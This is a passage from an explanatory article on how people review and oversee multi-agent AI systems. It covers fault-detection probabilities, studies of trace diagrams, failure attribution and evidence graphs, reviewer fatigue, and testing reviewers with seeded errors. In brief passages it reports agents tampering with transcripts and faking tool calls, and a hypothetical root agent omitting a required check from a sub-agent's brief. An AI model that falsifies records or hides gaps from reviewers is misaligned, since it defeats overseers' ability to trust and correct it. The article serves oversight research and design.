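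Results also depended on how the investigators defined a pattern. In a strict search, they found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with transcripts, while earlier, looser searches put the figure at about 50%. Both figures could be right under their own definitions, so a company that changes its definition between two months could see a large rise even if the agents' behavior hasn't changed.

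Labeling errors make small patterns harder to detect, even when the errors are random. Suppose the share of briefs with slanted sentences rises from 33.3% to 38.3%. If the model that checks the briefs catches 80% of the slanted ones and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones, the measured share will rise only from 33.3% to 36.8%. Detecting this smaller rise takes about twice as many runs as it would with error-free labels. A person should check a random sample of the model's labels, including briefs it marked as clean, to estimate its error rates.

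### Privacy and constant faults

Pooling traces also combines the private information in them. A reviewer in one department may have good reason to see its budgets or job applications, but a central analysis could expose them to everyone who works on it. Removing names isn't always enough to protect people's privacy. If a summary describes two applicants who took a career break because of illness, their manager can probably identify both.

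The ten reviewers above could avoid most of this risk by sharing only their counts. One would report 28 recommendations of A in 71 runs, and nobody else would need to read a trace. But counts cover only the questions the reviewers agreed on in advance. If they later wanted to know how often a brief called A reliable, someone would have to go back to the briefs.

Reviewers miss some patterns because they don't think to search for them. METR's early searches for deception didn't reveal the faked tool calls. METR noticed examples during follow-up work and only then searched specifically for tampering. That search still missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the main board. METR also asked an analysis agent to look for anything interesting. Many of the agent's claims didn't hold up, but it found some real conflicts between agents.

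A fault that has been present in every run is even harder to find. If all the briefs omit the safety certificate, software that groups similar briefs will put them together and show nothing unusual. If the root agent has favoured A since the first purchase, a test for a rise in A's share will find nothing, however many runs the company collects. To find a constant preference, the company would have to create its own comparison, for example by repeating past requests with the suppliers' names swapped.

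## What reviewers catch when they can see the delegation

Repeating old requests takes time and money, so most companies will rely on a person to read the run they already have. Suppose the purchasing manager's company keeps every brief in readable form and lets the manager open them. In one run, the root agent leaves the safety certificate out of the brief for the researcher assigned to B. The manager will catch the omission only if the review screen offers the brief and the manager opens it, notices the gap and acts on it.

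### The chance of catching a fault

These conditions form a chain, in which each probability assumes that the previous step has happened:

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{shown}) \times P(\text{opened}) \times P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{acted on})$$

With illustrative values of 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the manager catches about 15% of such faults, even though no single value looks disastrous.

| Change | Chance of catching the fault |
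|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The product always shows the evidence | 16% |
| Reviewers open the evidence twice as often | 29% |
| Reviewers who open it notice the fault 90% of the time | 22% |
| The product never shows the evidence | 0% |

The last row holds however skilled the reviewer is. It applies, for example, to faults visible only in a brief that OpenAI has encrypted.

Changing one value can also change another. If the product displayed every brief in full and the extra text cut the share that people open from 30% to 20%, the chance of catching the fault would fall to about 11%. Reviewers need access to the delegation structure to catch some faults, but access alone can help very little.

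### A diagram of the finished run

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested whether people judge an agent's work better when they can see how it was done. Their software, Trace2Flow, turns the trace of a finished run into a diagram. Each box is an operation, and the lines show which later operations use its output. Clicking a box shows its inputs, settings and results.

The 20 participants were aged 18 to 32 and used AI agents at least weekly. Each reviewed two or three finished tasks, at least one with the diagram and at least one without. Without the diagram, they saw the request, a checklist of completed steps and the output, much as in current chat products. The researchers replayed recorded runs, so everyone who reviewed a task saw the same error. Participants then judged whether the agent had completed the task and described its main steps and tools.

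They judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram (65%) and in 7 of 23 without it (30%).

| Task | Error | Correct without diagram | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen job applicants | The agent accepted a fictional place as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | The prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
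| List books | The prompt left out the separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add customer reviews | The agent read the old reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The book task is most like the case of the missing certificate. Participants knew from the task description that non-fiction needed its own sheet, but the diagram had only two branches. "There should be a third branch," one said. A purchasing manager who knows that the certificate matters could similarly notice that no step checks it. The diagram helped least with the fictional place, because participants needed to know geography to spot that error. If a researcher misread the expiry date on B's certificate, the mistake would be just as hard to catch from a diagram.

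People also did better when they compared sources, for example by checking the output against the prompt. They judged correctly in 17 of 23 sessions when they did this, but in only 1 of 10 when they checked the output alone. One participant saw three applications go in and three entries come out, and "assumed it worked". But participants chose how to review, so the careful ones may have both compared more and judged better.

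The overall improvement is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain. In the researchers' statistical model, the diagram multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 14, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 100. A bigger problem is that every run contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the diagram making people more suspicious. But many of those who found the errors credited the diagram, which suggests that suspicion isn't the whole explanation.

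The study also gave Trace2Flow favourable conditions. A language model draws part of the diagram, and the researchers had refined the software on the study's tasks. The runs involved one agent with several tools, so the results don't show how well people would follow a root agent and four sub-agents. The reported measures also leave out review time, which a company would need to know before asking its managers to review every purchase this way.

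### Finding the agent and step at fault

With many agents, even a good diagram may be too large to search by eye. Researchers have tried using software to identify the agent responsible for a failed run and the decisive step where it went wrong, a task they call failure attribution.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) created Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure, from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Their best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but the best result for the exact step was only 14.2%. Their simple methods read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly halve the section they search.

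Later methods do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the following results, as of August 2026, for methods that aren't given the correct answer to the original task. *StepFinder* (2026) gives the number of runs in each part.

| Part of Who&When | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems designed by an algorithm | 126 | 71.2% | 55.2% |
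| Systems designed by hand | 58 | 72.4% | 29.3% |

The 72.4% figure comes from an earlier method called CHIEF, and the others come from the new method running on Claude Opus 5. Better models explain some of the progress, since the simple step-by-step method on Opus 5 already finds 42.4% of the steps in the first part.

A reviewer may not need the exact step. In *DeFA* (2026), one test of the step-by-step method found the exact step in 27.2% of runs but came within three steps in 60.9%. In an 80-step run, a suggestion that narrow would save the reviewer a lot of reading, provided they remember that it is often wrong.

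These scores need to be compared with guessing, because a program can score well by always naming an early step if the decisive step usually comes early in a log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports only the gain over guessing by position. It also cites arguments that many failures have no single decisive step, and findings that results can change when the program receives the full trace instead of part of it.

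The causes of failure are clearer in a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, 12,326 in total. Inserted errors may differ from natural ones, though, and their labels can reveal where they are. Before testing on the benchmark, *BLADE* (2026) removed data that revealed the errors' locations. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out single-agent runs because software already does almost perfectly on them, so the remaining difficulty comes from runs with several agents.

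All of these tests start with a failed run, whereas the purchasing manager doesn't know whether the recommendation is wrong. If 5 of 100 recommendations were faulty, software that always names a culprit would name one for all 100. It would be useful after B turned out to have no certificate, but it would be a poor way to decide which recommendations to distrust.

### From a claim to its evidence

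A reviewer can also begin with a sentence in the final output and ask what supports it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built software that organises a run for this purpose. It works alongside Codex in six steps:

1. At fixed moments, such as before and after a tool call, LEDGER saves a record of the event and copies the session transcript.
2. Ordinary software sorts the transcript into messages, tool calls, results and other records. It flags rows it doesn't recognise instead of dropping them.
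3. A model groups closely related records, such as a command and its output, into what Kim and colleagues call evidence nodes. Files, tables and plots get nodes of their own.
4. The model groups these nodes into phases of the work: context, planning, inspection, execution, validation and claims.
5. The model draws labelled links between nodes. For example, a command "produces" a table, a test "checks" a change, and a table "supports" a claim.
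6. The reviewer selects a claim, follows the links backwards and opens the original records.

In the supplier run, the claim might be "all three suppliers hold a current safety certificate". The graph could link it to certificates for A and B but none for C. The manager would see the gap without reading any researcher's whole trace.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two Codex sessions. In one, an agent analysed air-quality data, and LEDGER's graph linked the reported daily pattern back to the tables, a failed script and its repair. In the other, an agent added a function to a Python library. After the first version passed its tests, the agent added a check for missing inputs and tested it separately. The agent's closing message mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

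These demonstrations show that the software can build a useful-looking graph, but not that people catch more errors with it. Kim and colleagues report no user study and no measurement of how often the links are right. They state that only the records are a faithful copy and that the model's grouping and links are interpretation. The model might link the claim about B to a page that merely uses the word "certified", so the reviewer still has to open the page. The model might also overlook a certificate that a researcher found.

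LEDGER also can't recover text that is missing from its source, such as an encrypted brief.

### Too much to review, or too scattered to follow

Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute describe two ways in which human oversight of multi-agent systems fails. In one, which they call saturation, agents produce more decisions than people can examine, so reviewers start to trust the output, approve by reflex and eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. This can go on for a long time before a serious error gets through.

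The other failure is illegibility, which can be a problem even when the reviewer has plenty of time. Every log entry may be readable, but the reasons for the result are spread across several agents and their messages to each other. The manager might understand all three research reports and still not know why the root agent chose A.

Against illegibility, Reid and colleagues recommend attaching a readable form to every handoff. It would list the objective, the sending and receiving agents, the delegated task and the relevant context. For the researcher on B, it might look like this, with the last four rows added to deal with faults from earlier examples:

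| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Recommend one of suppliers A, B and C for a two-year contract |
| Sending agent | Root agent |
| Receiving agent | Researcher for B |
| Delegated task | Report B's price, delivery record and safety certification |
| Relevant context | Two other researchers have the same task for A and C |
| Requirements from the manager | "The supplier must hold a current safety certificate" |
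| Sources and permissions | B's website, the certification body's register, news and customer reviews; reading only |
| What to return | Findings with links; for the certificate, "valid until" and a date, "expired", "none found" or "could not check" |
| Not passed on | The root agent's current ranking of the suppliers |

An empty requirements row is much easier to notice than a sentence missing from a paragraph. The form also makes the briefs for A, B and C easy to compare. But if the root agent writes a separate prose brief, the form may not match it, a weakness shared by the proposed readable copy of Codex briefs. It would be safer for the software to send the form itself as the brief and copy the manager's requirements word for word.

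Reid and colleagues also recommend a graph of how information moves between the agents, which would reveal some choices that no single form shows. For example, the manager would immediately see if the root agent had started three researchers on A and one each on B and C.

To prevent saturation, a company can limit the number of reviews per person, with different limits for different levels of risk. When the queue exceeds those limits, the company slows the agents down, pauses less important work or adds reviewers. It can let software approve low-risk, reversible actions and keep some decisions for people so that they stay in practice. Reviewers also need the authority to stop a run or undo its actions when they find a fault.

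Reviewing the delegation takes far less time than reading the traces. With 30 purchases a week and four briefs per purchase, spending two minutes on each brief takes four hours a week. Reading the traces of all five agents, at an hour per trace, would take 150 hours. The manager could read every form and open a trace only when something on the form looked wrong.

### Whether reviewers get worse with practice

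These estimates assume that reviewers stay equally good at the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of current agents makes this unlikely. They say "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice doing it themselves and become less able to recognise when it is wrong. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge similarly argued that the more an industrial machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

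Some of their evidence is about how people review agents now. Developers who oversee programming agents tend to trust that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other evidence is about the effects of using AI more generally, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The developers' shortcuts are a good reason to expect missed errors, but they don't show that reviewing caused a loss of skill, and writing essays is a different task from reviewing agents' work. A direct test would measure the same reviewers' skills before and after months of supervising agents.

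Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and developers train models on those approvals, the models will write more such summaries. Training on ratings from people who see only the result creates a similar problem. The loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk rather than something they have observed.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that users have to authorise while following a multi-step plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

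*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) gives the objection some support. The researchers used a model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent handled a delegated task in a way the user hadn't expected, and it identified 6,623. They sorted the failures into 23 categories, a classification they call MANDATE, and then asked 73 experienced users to rate five categories each. Users who had experienced a type of failure rated it about half a point easier to notice, on a five-point scale, than users who only thought it plausible.

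Experience may therefore teach people what to look for. But the same pattern would appear without any learning, because people know only about the failures they noticed. The ratings also measure how noticeable a failure seems from a written description, not whether anyone catches it at work.

The same study found that people generally rated the types of failure they considered more serious as harder to notice. One of these was unauthorised delegation, in which an agent starts unnecessary sub-agents or gives them too many permissions. It made up only 0.6% of the Reddit cases, but most users can't easily see it, so that figure is weak evidence of how common it is.

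Mitchell and colleagues want companies to schedule breaks, move people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, which would work well for catching skewed criteria. A purchasing manager who had written down equal weights for price and delivery would quickly notice that the root agent had given delivery 60%. Recording a view first takes extra effort, though, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

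### Which remedies have been tested

Mittal and colleagues make recommendations for each stage of a run. Before the run, the product could show how the agent understood the request and offer a rehearsal of the whole process. During the run, it could organise actions by goal instead of by time, and ask the person to step in when the terms of the task change. Afterwards, it could provide screenshots or a short replay so the person doesn't have to rely on the agent's own report.

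In the supplier run, the rehearsal would be the most useful of these because, like plan approval, it comes before any researcher starts. A replay would accurately show the researcher assigned to B reading web pages, but not what the brief had left out.

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Diagram of a finished run | A trial with 20 people, on runs with one agent and a known error |
| Software that names the agent and step at fault | Benchmarks of runs known to have failed |
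| Graph linking claims to evidence | Two demonstrations, with no measure of accuracy or benefit to reviewers |
| Readable handoff form, interaction graph and limits on reviewer load | Proposals by Reid and colleagues, with no trial reported |
| Rehearsals, progress by goal, and replays | Proposals by Mittal and colleagues, who cite research that supports showing people the plan first |
| Breaks, changes of task and recording one's own view first | Proposals by Mitchell and colleagues, based largely on research into other kinds of automation and AI use |

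A company doesn't need to wait for a trial before adopting a handoff form, because the form takes little effort to use and is easy to abandon. But the company should test whether its own reviewers catch more faults with the form.

### Testing a review process

A seeded error is a known fault that a tester places in the review queue. To make one, a tester could copy an old supplier run, remove the certificate requirement from the brief for B, delete the certificate check from the trace and adjust the recommendation to match. The tester then sends the copy to the manager with the real work. If the manager approves it, the tester withdraws it before anyone signs a contract.

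A tester can seed errors to find out where detection fails. With the illustrative values from earlier, the review screen would show the evidence for 90 of 100 seeded errors. Reviewers would open it for 27, notice about 16 and act on about 15, so getting them to open more briefs would achieve more than training them to read briefs more carefully. The product can log what reviewers open, but the tester would have to ask them what they noticed and what they decided to ignore.

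Small tests can give a false sense of security. Suppose a reviewer catches 20 of 20 seeded errors. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of a perfect score is $(1-m)^{20}$, and the highest miss rate that still gives at least a 5% chance of this is

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

So even a perfect score allows a miss rate of up to about 14%, with one-sided 95% confidence.

| Seeded errors, all caught | Miss rate could still be up to |
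|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The result applies only to faults like the seeded ones. A reviewer who catches 59 missing certificates may still overlook a slanted sentence. The queue also needs runs that the tester knows are clean, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

The rate of seeding also matters. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did.

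Those percentages won't carry over to reading briefs, which is a different task, but reviewers who almost never find a fault may also stop looking carefully. A company that seeded errors in half of its reviews for a week could measure a miss rate of 7%, while its reviewers miss 30% of errors during the rest of the year. Seeding errors in a realistic 1% of reviews avoids this problem, but it would then take 2,000 reviews to include 20 seeded errors, which is well over a year at 30 purchases a week.

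The company could instead permanently seed errors in, say, 5% of reviews. Reviewers would then face the same error rate in everyday work as in tests, and the more frequent errors might keep them alert. However, they would spend one review in twenty on an invented case. The seeded errors also have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests.

For faults that are hard to invent, Reid and colleagues suggest using real past cases. Experts examine a case with as much time and information as they need. The company then compares their findings with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

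Asking reviewers which failures they have seen misses many of them. In the MANDATE study, only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific failure without prompting, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 failure categories. When the researchers showed them examples, each category was familiar to at least one user.

A reconstruction test measures whether reviewers understood the run. After the review, the tester asks them what the agents did, why, on what evidence, and where a person could have stepped in. For the supplier run, the tester might ask which agent checked C's certificate. Reid and colleagues suggest scoring reviewers' accuracy, the handoffs they missed, the time they took to understand the run, and their confidence. A confident wrong answer is particularly worrying because that reviewer has no reason to look again.

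Reviewers can understand a run and still misjudge it. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants recalled an average of 94% of the agent's main steps with the diagram and 78% without it, but even with the diagram they misjudged 8 of 23 runs. A company should therefore use both reconstruction tests and seeded errors.

The time people spend on each item is the easiest measure to collect, since software can record it automatically. Nobody can read 1,000 words of briefs in 20 seconds. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the runs become more complicated. Review times can also fall because the reviewer has become more skilled, and a long time can include time away from the screen.

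These measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, and managers could misuse them to judge staff. If a company rewarded longer review times, people would leave the window open. The company would do better to place more seeded errors where review times are unusually short, to find out whether the faster reviewers are missing anything.
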